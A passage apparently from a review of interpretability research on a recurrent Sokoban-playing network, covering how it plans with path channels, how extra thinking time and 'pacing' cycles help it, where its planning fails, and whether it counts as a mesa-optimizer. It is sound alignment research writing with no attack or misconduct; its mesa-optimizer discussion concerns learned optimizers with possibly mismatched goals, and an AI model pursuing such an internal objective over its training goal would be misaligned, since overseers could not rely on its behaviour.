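When a path runs into a wall, it stops growing. The negative value at the wall also travels back along the path, because a kernel that passes on positive values passes on negative ones too. This weakens the path and gives an alternative a chance to grow.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a large 20×20 level with one long route. The network extends a path backward from the target until it reaches a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The straight kernels have larger weights, so the path first continues straight, but it meets a wall, turns and then meets another wall. A negative signal from the second wall spreads back toward the junction and weakens the straight path. The turn at the junction then becomes active, and the path grows along it until it joins the part coming from the box.

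The negative signal undoes a path by traveling from its dead end back toward where the path started growing. This path grew backward from the target, so its dead end is where the box would have started, and the forward kernels carry the signal toward the target. When a path grows forward from a box, the backward kernels carry the signal from the dead end back toward the box.

To test this account, the researchers made the values at the second wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the dead end, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a planned path was next to a square with a negative value and had lost more than half its activation in a single step. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure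 to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between two directions at the same square.

### One box with two equal routes

The network selects a direction through what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small advantage quickly becomes decisive.

Suppose a box is at row 2, column 2 and its target is at row 4, column 4, with no walls between them. The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Both routes take four pushes.

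The down-first route needs "box down" at rows 2 and 3 of column 2, then "box right" at columns 2 and 3 of row 4. The right-first route needs "box right" at columns 2 and 3 of row 2, then "box down" at rows 2 and 3 of column 4. Signals from the box and the target start both routes, and the kernels connect them. The routes share only the box's own square (row 2, column 2), where they need different directions.

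A made-up example shows how the tie breaks. Suppose that at each update, a channel's new value is twice its old value minus the other channel's old value, limited to between 0 and 1. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the values become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, and then 1 and 0. The difference triples at each update until the values reach their limits. Without the subtraction, "down" would rise to 1 and "right" to 0.96 after one update, so both would remain.

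Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in a level with two equally good routes. At first the network represented both with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger route, which went down first, had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can store a later push in a different direction without suppressing it.

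### From the plan to the next move

To push a box down, the player has to stand above it. One set of kernels therefore copies the "box down" plan, shifted up one square, into a "player down" channel. The player channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the player's current position to the boxes.

The network then extracts a single move from the whole route. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the planned move at the player's square. The network spreads the strongest of these signals across the whole board, and its output layers convert that signal into an action. When the researchers edited these channels to indicate a random direction, the network very reliably moved in that direction.

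After the move, the new picture shows the player or box in its new position. Signals from this picture cancel the part of the plan the network has just carried out, while the rest remains in memory.

Some of the network's behavior is still unexplained. To save steps, it sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, but the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the network's plan, even when the new plan is no better. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed one trained network in full detail. Their evidence about other copies comes from a replication on four other training seeds and from networks trained separately for three papers, which perform similarly and all benefit from extra computation.

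### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper reported no sign that the DRC compares complete plans, though with low confidence. Its probes were not well suited to finding such comparisons, because a probe trained to predict the network's eventual actions learns to ignore plans that the network represents for a while and then rejects.

Under the 2024 paper's definition, a network must generate, evaluate and select among plans to count as searching. The study of the weights showed that two routes for a box can be active in the DRC at the same time, so the network clearly generates alternatives. It also selects among them. It is less clear whether the strength of a path channel counts as an evaluation of where the plan leads.

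There is a good case that the network evaluates the paths it considers. The strength with which it represents a path falls when the kernels extend that path into a wall, even before the player has moved, and rises when other parts of the path support it. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, cautiously describes this strength as "sort of a value function". A value function estimates how good a position or plan is, and search programs use one to choose between the options they have explored.

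This value signal does not always favor the shorter route. In one experiment, researchers built a level where a box can reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and placed both routes in the network's memory, each with two squares missing near the target. The network completed both and then kept the longer one, whose signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route. It picked whichever route connected first or most strongly, even though every extra step reduced its reward in training.

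In ordinary levels, this rule still usually gives a short route. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short route tends to connect before a long one, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removes the competing routes. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths in a similar way. It explores outward one step at a time and stops when it first reaches the goal, without comparing finished routes. If it started with two half-built routes and no record of their lengths, it could also end up with the longer one. The experiment therefore rules out a final comparison of the two routes by length, but the network could still be using search.

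A normal Sokoban solver searches through whole board positions, each of which records the place of every box. The DRC's path channels instead record directions at individual squares, with a rough division between sooner and later. They can represent competing routes for a box, but the evidence does not show the network comparing two complete solutions for all four boxes. The DRC performs a limited search over routes if local competition between partial plans counts as search, but nobody has found it choosing between complete solutions according to their predicted results.

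The paper on path channels is now worded more carefully on this point. When it first appeared in 2025, its title began *Interpreting learned search*. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues published in 2026 drops "search" from the title, and its abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The claim about mesa-optimization has not softened in the same way. The researchers still write in the revised paper that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", and the talk calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

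### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends partly on the definition. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an early version of the 2024 paper, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) describe mesa-optimizers as AIs that "have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning". In the talk, Taufeeque and colleagues define one as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer. The DRC fits both descriptions fairly well, because training produced it and it builds and revises plans that bring boxes to targets.

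Hubinger and colleagues ask for more, since their definition requires search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Even if the competition between paths counts as search, the objective is hard to locate. There are three candidates:

- The channels that mark targets tell the network where paths should end, but they do not score plans.
- The path channels give plans different strengths, but the strength has no separate term for the number of steps.
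- The value head estimates future reward. However, it produces this estimate after the last tick, and the estimate does not feed back into the choice of a plan. The researchers suspect that it mostly counts active squares in the path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the path strengths as the network's learned value function, and the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between the network's goal and the reward used in training. Another reading is that the kernels favor short plans without representing any objective. Training shaped them so that paths start at targets, stop there and usually take a short route, much as a designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in. The comparison only concerns whether the objective is in the network or in the process that shaped it, because the DRC, unlike a bottle cap, produces and rejects alternatives.

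*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about early work at the research organization FAR AI, describes a convolutional network that finds a path between two points in a maze by eliminating dead ends. Because the network can connect any two points, the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for it to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC can likewise plan toward targets anywhere on the board, but its goal is always to put boxes on them.

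FAR AI researchers called the DRC a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about their replication of it, before anyone had worked out how the path channels operate. They added that it was not clear the network would "behave as a utility maximizer", a system that consistently chooses whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. The two-route experiment supports that doubt, because the network kept a 13-square route when a 7-square one was complete.

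The DRC is therefore at most a borderline mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the objective inside the network without changing the picture or the path kernels. For example, they could edit the target channels so that an empty square registers as a target, then test whether the network plans a complete route to it and prefers that route to one leading to a real target.

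## Extra thinking time and pacing in Sokoban

The DRC builds its plan tick by tick but has only three ticks before its first move, so it often starts to act while it is still extending its planned paths. Researchers can make it stay in place and run for more ticks to find out how many of its failures come from acting on an unfinished plan. The network also gains ticks on its own by walking in circles before it touches a box.

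### More computation before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested this on trained networks. At the start of a level, they replaced the network's chosen move with an action that did nothing, up to ten times in a row. The network received the same picture each time but kept updating its memory, so ten of these thinking steps gave a DRC(3,3) 30 extra ticks. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the solve rate rose by about five percentage points.

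A simpler recurrent network, which stored its memory as a flat list of numbers instead of a grid laid out like the board, did not improve with extra thinking time. Memory and extra time are therefore not enough, and the network must also have learned a computation worth continuing.

Guez and colleagues treated this as evidence of planning because they judged planning by behavior. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. One objection is that extra ticks might only make the network deeper, so that it recognizes more complicated patterns without planning.

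To see what the extra ticks do, Bush and colleagues held their own DRC still for five steps in 1,000 levels and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan's F1 score, which compares the plan with what the network later does, rose over the ticks. This means that the plan became more complete and more settled, but only the solve rate can show whether it was right.

In their replication, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. The rate then fell slightly as the number of steps rose to 16. They found the same kind of gain in a DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move.

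### Levels won and lost with six thinking steps

A gain of 4.7 points could mean that thinking helps on a few levels and changes nothing on the rest. For each medium level, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network's results with and without six thinking steps. The return in the table is the total reward for the level.

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
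| Solved only with thinking | 6.87% |
| Solved only without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher return with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return with thinking | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, same or higher return with thinking | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, lower return with thinking | 1.36% |

The solve rates follow from adding up the rows:

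without thinking: 2.23 + 18.98 + 50.16 + 5.26 = 76.63%

with thinking: 6.87 + 18.98 + 50.16 + 5.26 = 81.27%.

With extra thinking time, the network solves 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail and fails 3% of those it would otherwise solve, gaining about three levels for every one it loses. If someone could pick the better option for each level in advance, the solve rate would be 83.5%, so thinking only when it helps would be better than always thinking.

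Among levels that the network solves with or without extra thinking, thinking also raises the return on about a quarter and lowers it on 7%. These returns apparently exclude the penalty for thinking steps. Half of all levels end with exactly the same return as before, which would be very unlikely if six thinking steps had reduced the return by the usual 0.1 points each, or 0.6 in total. The table therefore measures the benefit of thinking without a step penalty, whereas a network that paces is penalized for every step.

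### Fewer greedy pushes

The reward encourages early pushes because the network earns a point as soon as it pushes a box onto a target, while the discounted bonus for finishing comes much later. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore suspected that the network fails some levels by pushing the nearest box onto a target too soon.

*Pacing Outside the Box* examines the levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but fails with none. With thinking, the network places its first box on a target about four steps later, on average. It also places the second and third boxes later, but the fourth sooner. In these successful attempts, the network gives up some early reward to keep the level solvable.

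Part of the effect is trivial, because a network that has to wait can't make an early push that ruins the level. But even without extra thinking time, the network takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. So in many levels, the extra time must lead to a better plan, not just prevent early mistakes.

The level described earlier, where pushing a second box to its target blocks a third, is one of these cases. With six thinking steps, the network pushes the second box to its target first and solves the level.

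Extra thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search program, to find the shortest solution to each level. Levels that took the network more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer solutions, but the number of positions A* examined was a poor predictor of how much thinking the network needed. A level can have a short solution and many plausible alternatives, or a long solution and few alternatives, and the second kind seems to benefit more from extra thinking. This fits how the network plans, since it extends its paths by only a few squares per tick.

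With extra thinking steps, the DRC(1,1) also pushes boxes less greedily, but the additional levels it solves do not get longer as the number of steps increases. Its plan is also less accurate, with an F1 score of about 60% in these tests, compared with 84% for the DRC(3,3). More time helps the smaller network finish the plans it can build, but apparently does not let it build much longer ones.

In another level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network still solves the puzzle when given time to think, but takes more moves. Without thinking time, it pushes one box partway, puts two others on their targets, and finishes the first on its way back to the fourth. With six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and then has to double back for the other three.

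Such losses are less surprising because the network has no known way to check a whole solution for all four boxes, so more time can lead it to settle on a worse order of pushes. The network failed to solve some larger levels with any amount of thinking time that Taufeeque and colleagues tried.

### How the benefit changes during training

The ability to use extra time appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the network began to benefit reliably only once probes could read the plan fairly accurately.

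Many things improve together early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence that the plan causes the benefit. The evidence is stronger when combined with the interventions, in which changing the plan changed the network's behavior.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their network for much longer, over two billion training steps. They measured the benefit of extra thinking time as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of this benefit appeared in the first 70 million training steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

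On medium levels, the network became less dependent on extra thinking time as training continued. Its solve rate there without thinking steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it learned better heuristics, perhaps including when an early push is safe and when to wait. Alternatively, the same planning process may have become more efficient and got further in its first three ticks. Either change would leave fewer medium levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, while many hard levels would still need more computation than the network gets before it moves.

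### Walking in circles

The DRC's only actions are the four moves, so it has no separate thinking step. Each move gives it three more ticks, whether or not the move is useful, so walking toward a box also gives it time to plan.

Newer Sokoban networks show the same effect. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks that pass through their layers only once per move. They compared a two-layer network with a four-layer one by measuring how much of the player's later route probes could read from each. The four-layer network began with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well. The shallower network seems to make up for doing less computation per move by continuing to plan as it moves.

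Pacing also gives the network time, but makes no progress on the level. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes the walking as if the agent were "buying time". In one example from Taufeeque and colleagues, the player walks back and forth several times before pushing a box. When they give the network six thinking steps first, it goes straight to a box and solves the level in fewer moves.

A rough calculation shows when the time is worth its price. A six-step cycle costs 0.6 points, and placing the last box and finishing the level earns 11. Ignoring discounting, and the penalties that keep adding up in a failed level, the cycle pays if it raises the chance of finishing by more than

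0.6 / 11 ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

Discounting increases the penalty for pacing. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, a six-step delay reduces the value of every later reward by about 17% (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83).

Six free thinking steps raise the solve rate on medium levels by less than five percentage points on average, so pacing for six steps at the start of every medium level would probably reduce reward. The fully trained network has even less room to improve on the unfiltered levels used in training, since it already solves over 99% of them. Pacing can increase reward only if it happens mainly where the network is likely to make a mistake.

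### Evidence that pacing provides useful computation

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded every cycle the network made on the medium validation levels and merged those that overlapped, which left 13,702 cycles. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most damage.

The cycles also tend to begin when the plan is poor. The plan's F1 score averages 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% elsewhere. The plan then improves faster than usual: on hard levels, the score rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. On medium levels, the figures are 1.40 and 0.84. There, the researchers compared cycles with moves made at similar times in levels where the network was not pacing, so the difference does not arise simply because plans improve quickly early in a level.

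These rates still do not show that walking in circles is an especially good way to plan, because a poor plan has more room to improve whatever the player does in the meantime. The gains from one cycle are also modest. At 0.96 to 1.40 points per step, a six-step cycle would add about 6 to 8 points, between a third and a half of the gap between 51% and 68%.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. If the network paces because its plan needs more computation, giving it that computation another way should make the pacing unnecessary. Adding six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that otherwise began in the first five steps.

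In another test, whenever the network was about to begin a cycle of *N* steps, the researchers held it still for *N* steps instead. Waiting and cycling both leave the player and boxes in the same positions after the same number of network ticks. In at least 60% of cases, the network then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps as it had after the real cycle. The median solution on the unfiltered training levels is 30 steps long, so the match often covers most of the remaining game.

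In 82.4% of cases, the network also began no new cycle during the *N* steps after the replacement. If the thinking steps had been useless, it should usually have started the postponed cycle as soon as it could move. After real cycles, it began no new cycle in 98.8% of cases, though this figure may be slightly high because the researchers merged overlapping cycles. Thinking steps therefore replace most, but not all, of what a cycle does.

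The replacement test is good evidence that the computation during a cycle matters more than the walking. A random disturbance might also have interrupted the cycles, but it probably wouldn't have led the network to take the same path it took after a real cycle.

Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an added action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. A network that paces to gain computation time could use this action instead. But retraining can change a network in many other ways, and the solve rate fell from 70% to 60%. This experiment is therefore less direct evidence about the original network than replacing that network's own cycles.

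### Does the network decide to think?

In their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network "seeks test-time compute when needed". This could mean only that training rewarded pacing because it tended to prevent mistakes, or it could mean that the network detects that its plan is unfinished and paces in response. The replacement test shows that the computation is useful, which fits both readings.

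There is some evidence that training at least allows the DRC to pace. The ResNet, trained for the same number of steps, almost never walks in cycles, so that amount of training is enough to remove cycles that do serious harm. Cycles seriously harm the ResNet because it has no memory, so it computes the same move probabilities whenever it returns to a position and may go around forever. A short cycle harms the DRC much less. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training removes very harmful cycles than that the DRC's cycles survived because they are useful.

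Some of the DRC's cycles look accidental. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths from the player to the box. The player takes three steps along the right-hand path, then returns to the start and takes the left-hand path. By then the network's planned route already reaches the box, so the detour looks more like a failure to settle on one path than a search for a better plan. When the researchers wrote one of the paths into the network's memory on the first step only, the player followed it without turning back.

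The DRC(1,1) also paces at the start of levels, but extra thinking steps remove only about 60% of its cycles, compared with 75% for the larger network. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental.

The network also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable. More computation cannot help there, because no plan would work. These cycles need not be explained as thinking, because every step carries the same 0.1-point penalty, and once the remaining boxes are stuck, circling is no worse than any other harmless move.

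If the network decided to pace, it might keep some record of doing so. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read from the network's memory whether the player was in a cycle. The probe's F1 score was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for one that always predicts a cycle. That baseline implies that the player was in a cycle at about 7% of the steps tested. The researchers conclude that the network does not represent whether it is pacing.

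That conclusion may be too strong. The probe's training data excluded the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles begin in those steps. A network could also respond to an unfinished plan without recording that it has started to pace, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature without recording how long the heater has been on.

A simpler explanation is that the cycles arise without a decision to think. While the plan is incomplete, the planned directions at the player's square may be weak or change from one tick to the next, so the player might walk one way and then come back. This wandering gives the plan time to grow, and once a route is strong enough, the player follows it. Training could favor wandering over an early push because it ruins fewer levels. The low plan scores at the start of cycles fit both explanations equally well.

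Some newer agents have an explicit rule for how long to compute. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before each move. It stops at the first repetition *l* for which

D(p(l−1), p(l)) < τ,

where p(l) is the set of move probabilities after repetition *l*, *D* measures how much they have changed since the previous one, and τ is a threshold that the designers choose. On Boxoban levels, this agent runs more repetitions when more pushes remain, but only in the episodes it solves. Its computation therefore varies with the position, although a rule supplied by its designers determines when it stops.

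Nobody has found a comparable stopping signal in the DRC. Researchers could look for one by finding activations that track whether the plan is complete, then changing them without changing the planned path. If the network paced when those activations were set to indicate an incomplete plan, and stopped pacing when they were set to indicate a complete one, that would be much stronger evidence that it decides when to think.

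## Where the Sokoban network's planning fails

With six thinking steps, the DRC still fails about 19% of medium levels, and it fails some very simple levels no matter how many steps it is given. Researchers have found three weaknesses that help explain these failures. The plan fades with distance, which is the only one of the three with a known fix. The network also plans for each box separately, even when the boxes interfere with one another, and it tends to keep the first connected route it finds.

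### Plans that fade with distance

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network's range on levels where the player has to move boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, through vertical lanes that zigzag up and down. There is only one route, and adding lanes makes it longer. The network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 upward, however many thinking steps it got. In the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes and then could not find the rest of the route.

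The same network solved the 20×20 level described earlier, in which its plan runs into a dead end and backs out again, so board size alone doesn't explain the failure. It failed only when the researchers enlarged that level to 40×40. Pictures of the path channels on the larger board show that it failed because the planned path gets weaker the farther it extends and never gets past 10 to 15 squares.

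A toy calculation shows why waiting does not help. The numbers are invented, and the real network is more complicated because it limits how strong a signal can get. Suppose a path signal starts at strength 1, keeps 80% of its strength each time it moves to the next square, and counts as part of the plan only while it is above 0.1. After *n* squares its strength is 0.8ⁿ, which stays above 0.1 as long as

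n < ln(0.1) / ln(0.8) ≈ 10.3.

The signal therefore reaches 10 squares. Extra ticks give it time to get that far, but it is still too weak at the eleventh square after a thousand ticks. Extending its reach requires changing the weights.

| Weights multiplied by | Strength kept per square | Reach | Strength after one trip around a four-square loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10 squares | 0.41 |
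| 1.2 | 0.96 | 56 squares | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | No limit | 1.57 |

Fading is useful because it removes stray pieces of path that connect to nothing. In the last column, at 1.12 per square, the signal instead grows as it travels. The signal in a stray path that forms a loop would then get stronger with every pass, so the network would keep wrong paths as well as right ones.

The real repair worked similarly. In their paper on path channels, first titled *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) multiplied two sets of weights by 1.2. One set brings each layer the hidden values of the layer below, and the other brings it its own values from the previous tick. Without retraining, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

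In the main text of the paper's final version, Taufeeque and colleagues credit a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, as mentioned earlier. In an appendix, they instead credit 1.2 and report that 1.4 can trap the plan in loops. The appendix describes the experiment in more detail, so 1.2 is probably right.

Even with the repair, the network can only handle corridors up to a certain length. The area inside the outer walls grows from 169 squares on a 15×15 board to 529 on a 25×25 board, so if the lanes are packed equally densely, the longest corridor it can handle is about three times as long as before the repair.

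The original range fits the boards the network trained on. A training level is 8×8 inside its outer walls, so a box and its target are at most seven squares apart in each direction, or 14 in total. A box may need a longer route to get around obstacles, but training probably did little to reward carrying a signal much beyond 15 squares.

A corridor with five lanes is much longer than 15 squares, so the network cannot have planned the whole route before setting off. It must plan in stretches, with a new signal starting from the box each time the box moves. Fading therefore does not explain why the network stops partway through a longer corridor, where the next stretch looks just like the last one.

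The network may need some signal from the target to tell forward from back. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. In a long corridor, a box in the middle may be too far from its target to get this signal.

### Two boxes for one target

The network also fails on a board of ordinary size. In one medium level with two boxes near a target on the right, it pushes one box onto the target, pushes it off, puts the other there instead, and keeps swapping them indefinitely.

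The network gains no reward by swapping the boxes. It loses a point when it takes the first box off the target and gains one only some steps later, when it puts the other box there, by which time discounting has made the point worth slightly less. The network would do better to leave the first box on the target and wander around.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem Gerald Sussman described in 1973 that defeats planners that handle one goal at a time. In the usual example, block C is on block A, and block B stands by itself on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only a block with nothing on top of it can move.

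A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. A planner that starts with "B on C" puts B on C at once, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, so the planner has to take the pile apart to move A. The solution is to alternate between the goals. The planner moves C to the table to prepare for "A on B", puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

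The Sokoban failure is similar in that each success undoes the previous one. But both of Sussman's goals belong in the solution, and the planner only has to find the right order. In the Sokoban level, no order would work because two boxes cannot share a target, so the network has to send one box somewhere else.

The network may miss this because of how it builds its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it considers each box separately. If two boxes are close to the same target, the planned paths of both can connect to it, and nobody has found anything in the network that reserves a target for a particular box.

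In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in the network that marks the boxes and targets still to be matched, with an F1 score of 93%. So the network probably has the information that the target is already taken, but this doesn't specify which box should end up there. Once the network pushes the first box off, the target is free again and both boxes can connect to it as before.

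This explanation is untested, but researchers could check it by suppressing the path between one of the two boxes and the shared target. If the network then took that box to another target and finished the level, the double connection would be the likely cause of the failure. If it still failed, the cause would be something else, perhaps difficulty finding a route to the other target.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that such cases are rare and that the network usually succeeds when boxes depend on one another. For example, it uses six thinking steps to solve the earlier level in which pushing the second box too late blocks a third, so it can evidently take some interactions into account.

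### Keeping the first route that connects

In the experiment described earlier, the network kept a 13-square route over a 7-square one because the longer route's signal was stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the stronger signal to the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, which have larger weights than the kernels that add turns.

By itself, this mistake does little harm. Six extra pushes lower the score by 0.6 points, compared with the roughly 11 points the network earns for solving a level, and the box still reaches its target. The mistake is more serious when the first route to connect gets in the way of another box, because the network then makes a push it cannot undo and can fail the whole level. Many of the levels it solves only with extra thinking time seem to be of this kind.

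The researchers wrote both nearly finished routes into the network's memory, so the result shows what the network selects for, but not how often it makes this mistake in ordinary play.

A more natural test would use levels that have both a short, winding route and a slightly longer, straight one. If the network often took the straight route, the preference would affect its normal play too.

The network's commitment to a plan is not always permanent, since it usually recovers when researchers stop forcing a worse plan on it. In one nearly empty level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, it switched from a roundabout plan to a simpler route as soon as they stopped editing its memory. An open board leaves room for such corrections, but on a narrow one the box may already be stuck.

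### Levels made by people

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on human-designed levels from collections that Borgar Þorsteinsson had compiled online. Some are much larger than the training levels or have more than four boxes. For large levels, they raised the move limit from 120 to 1,000.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
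| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The first row is similar to the network's result on the hard Boxoban levels, where it solves 42.8% without thinking steps and 49.7% with six. In the other rows, the network seems to get worse as boards get larger, but the larger levels are also harder in other ways.

The results for individual collections separate the two effects better. Without thinking steps, the network solves about half of the 110 levels in Sokoban Jr. 1, Sokoban Jr. 2 and Simple Sokoban that are more than 10 squares long on both sides. It solves under 1% of the roughly 370 levels of that size in all the other collections. The largest levels it solves measure 18×21 and 14×27, each almost four times the area of a training level.

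The network's results vary just as much on small levels. It solves 87% of Dimitri & Yorick, a set made for children with at most five boxes per level, and 93% with two thinking steps. It solves none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, although none is longer than 10 squares in both directions. The collections where the network solved no levels were also difficult for the researchers, who tried the puzzles themselves. How hard a level is for people therefore seems to matter more than its size.

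Taufeeque and colleagues also varied the thinking time, from no steps to 128, doubling it each time after the first two steps. On most collections, two to four steps helped a little and more did not. A few levels behaved differently:

- One level in the XSokoban collection needed 128 thinking steps, or 384 ticks.
- Another level needed at least 32.
- A third level went the other way. The network solved it with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more.

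The level that needed 128 steps is weak evidence of very long planning. The network was tested with eight amounts of thinking, and each may produce a slightly different plan, so one might succeed by luck. The level that needed 32 steps is more convincing because the network also solved it with 64 and 128. The loss at 32 steps also persisted at 64 and 128.

Waiting itself may cause such losses. In training, the picture changed after almost every move, so the network rarely processed the same picture many times in a row. After 32 thinking steps, it has processed the same picture for 96 ticks, and its memory may have drifted into a state that never came up in training. It may also have had time to replace a good plan with a worse one, as it does on some ordinary levels. Reading the plan after each step would show which of these happened.

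### A substitute for the output stage

The DRC's output stage, which turns its memory into a move, has separate weights for every square and so accepts only a 10×10 board. The layers before it can run on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the output stage to test the network on larger levels, which complicates the results on those levels.

Their substitute starts with probes that predict the next move from the last layer's values at each square. It then combines the average of these predictions over the board, their maximum, and the share of squares where the prediction is positive. The researchers tuned this combination on 3,000 Boxoban levels to choose the same moves as the original output stage. The substitute has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the part it replaces, and it matches the original on 77.9% of moves in medium levels.

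A 77.9% match rate leaves a lot of disagreement for a game in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. If each move had an independent 77.9% chance of matching, the two versions would agree on all 30 moves of a typical solution only about once in 1,800 attempts (0.779³⁰ ≈ 0.0006). The network still solves hundreds of levels with the substitute, so many of the differences must be harmless, such as walking around the other side of an obstacle. Others may leave a box stuck in a corner even though the network's internal plan was right.

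For this reason, the results on human-made levels are better evidence of what the network can do than of what it can't. A solved 14×27 level shows that the planning layers work on a board of that size, but an unsolved one might mean either that the plan was bad or that the substitute misread a good plan. The results for levels within the training size also seem to come from the substitute, although the original output stage could in principle handle most of them. Running the network with each output stage on the same 10×10 levels would show how much of the failure rate comes from the substitute.

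A larger board also dilutes the whole-board averages that the network feeds back to every square. One active square adds 1/100 of its value to the average on a 10×10 board, but 1/1600 on a 40×40 board. Some failures on large boards may come from this dilution rather than from a limit on how far a path can grow.

The evidence for the three weaknesses varies in strength. The complete network swapped two boxes on a standard Boxoban level, so that failure does not depend on the substitute. The finding that the network chose the longer route also stands, because it visibly suppressed the shorter route in its path channels, before any output stage was involved.

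The zig-zag failures involve the substitute, but it is unlikely to be their main cause. The path fades inside the network on the 40×40 board, and larger weights in the planning layers let the network solve zig-zags it had failed. However, larger weights might also make the planned move easier for the substitute to detect. Researchers could rule this out by showing that the plan in a 16×16 zig-zag level is incomplete before they scale the weights and complete afterward.

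### Maze networks with the opposite weakness

A network of this general kind can avoid fading. The small maze network mentioned earlier also repeats the same convolutional computation. It blocks off every dead end, then every square that has become a dead end as a result, and so on until only the path from start to goal is left.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a network of the same design on many more kinds of maze. It had trained only on 9×9 mazes, but with 3,000 repetitions of its computation, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size they tried, up to 99×99. It handled larger sizes far better than the DRC did, although a maze is much easier than a Sokoban level.

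The network failed when the researchers changed the mazes in ways that look less demanding than making them ten times as wide. In training, the starting square always had only one open neighbor. When the researchers allowed it to have several, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The failure rate was about the same on larger mazes.

The training mazes also had no loops, so there was exactly one path between any two squares. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, accuracy dropped quickly, and running the network for more than 30 repetitions made no difference. Filling dead ends also fails on loops, because a loop has no dead end to start from, so the whole loop stays in the answer. Across 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched that of a dead-end-filling program 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

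Filling dead ends still works when the start has several open neighbors, but the network often fails on these mazes. It seems to have learned something close to the general method, but one that also depends on the number of open neighbors at the start, which never varied in training. A test that changed only the size of the maze would have missed this failure and suggested that the network had learned to solve mazes in general.

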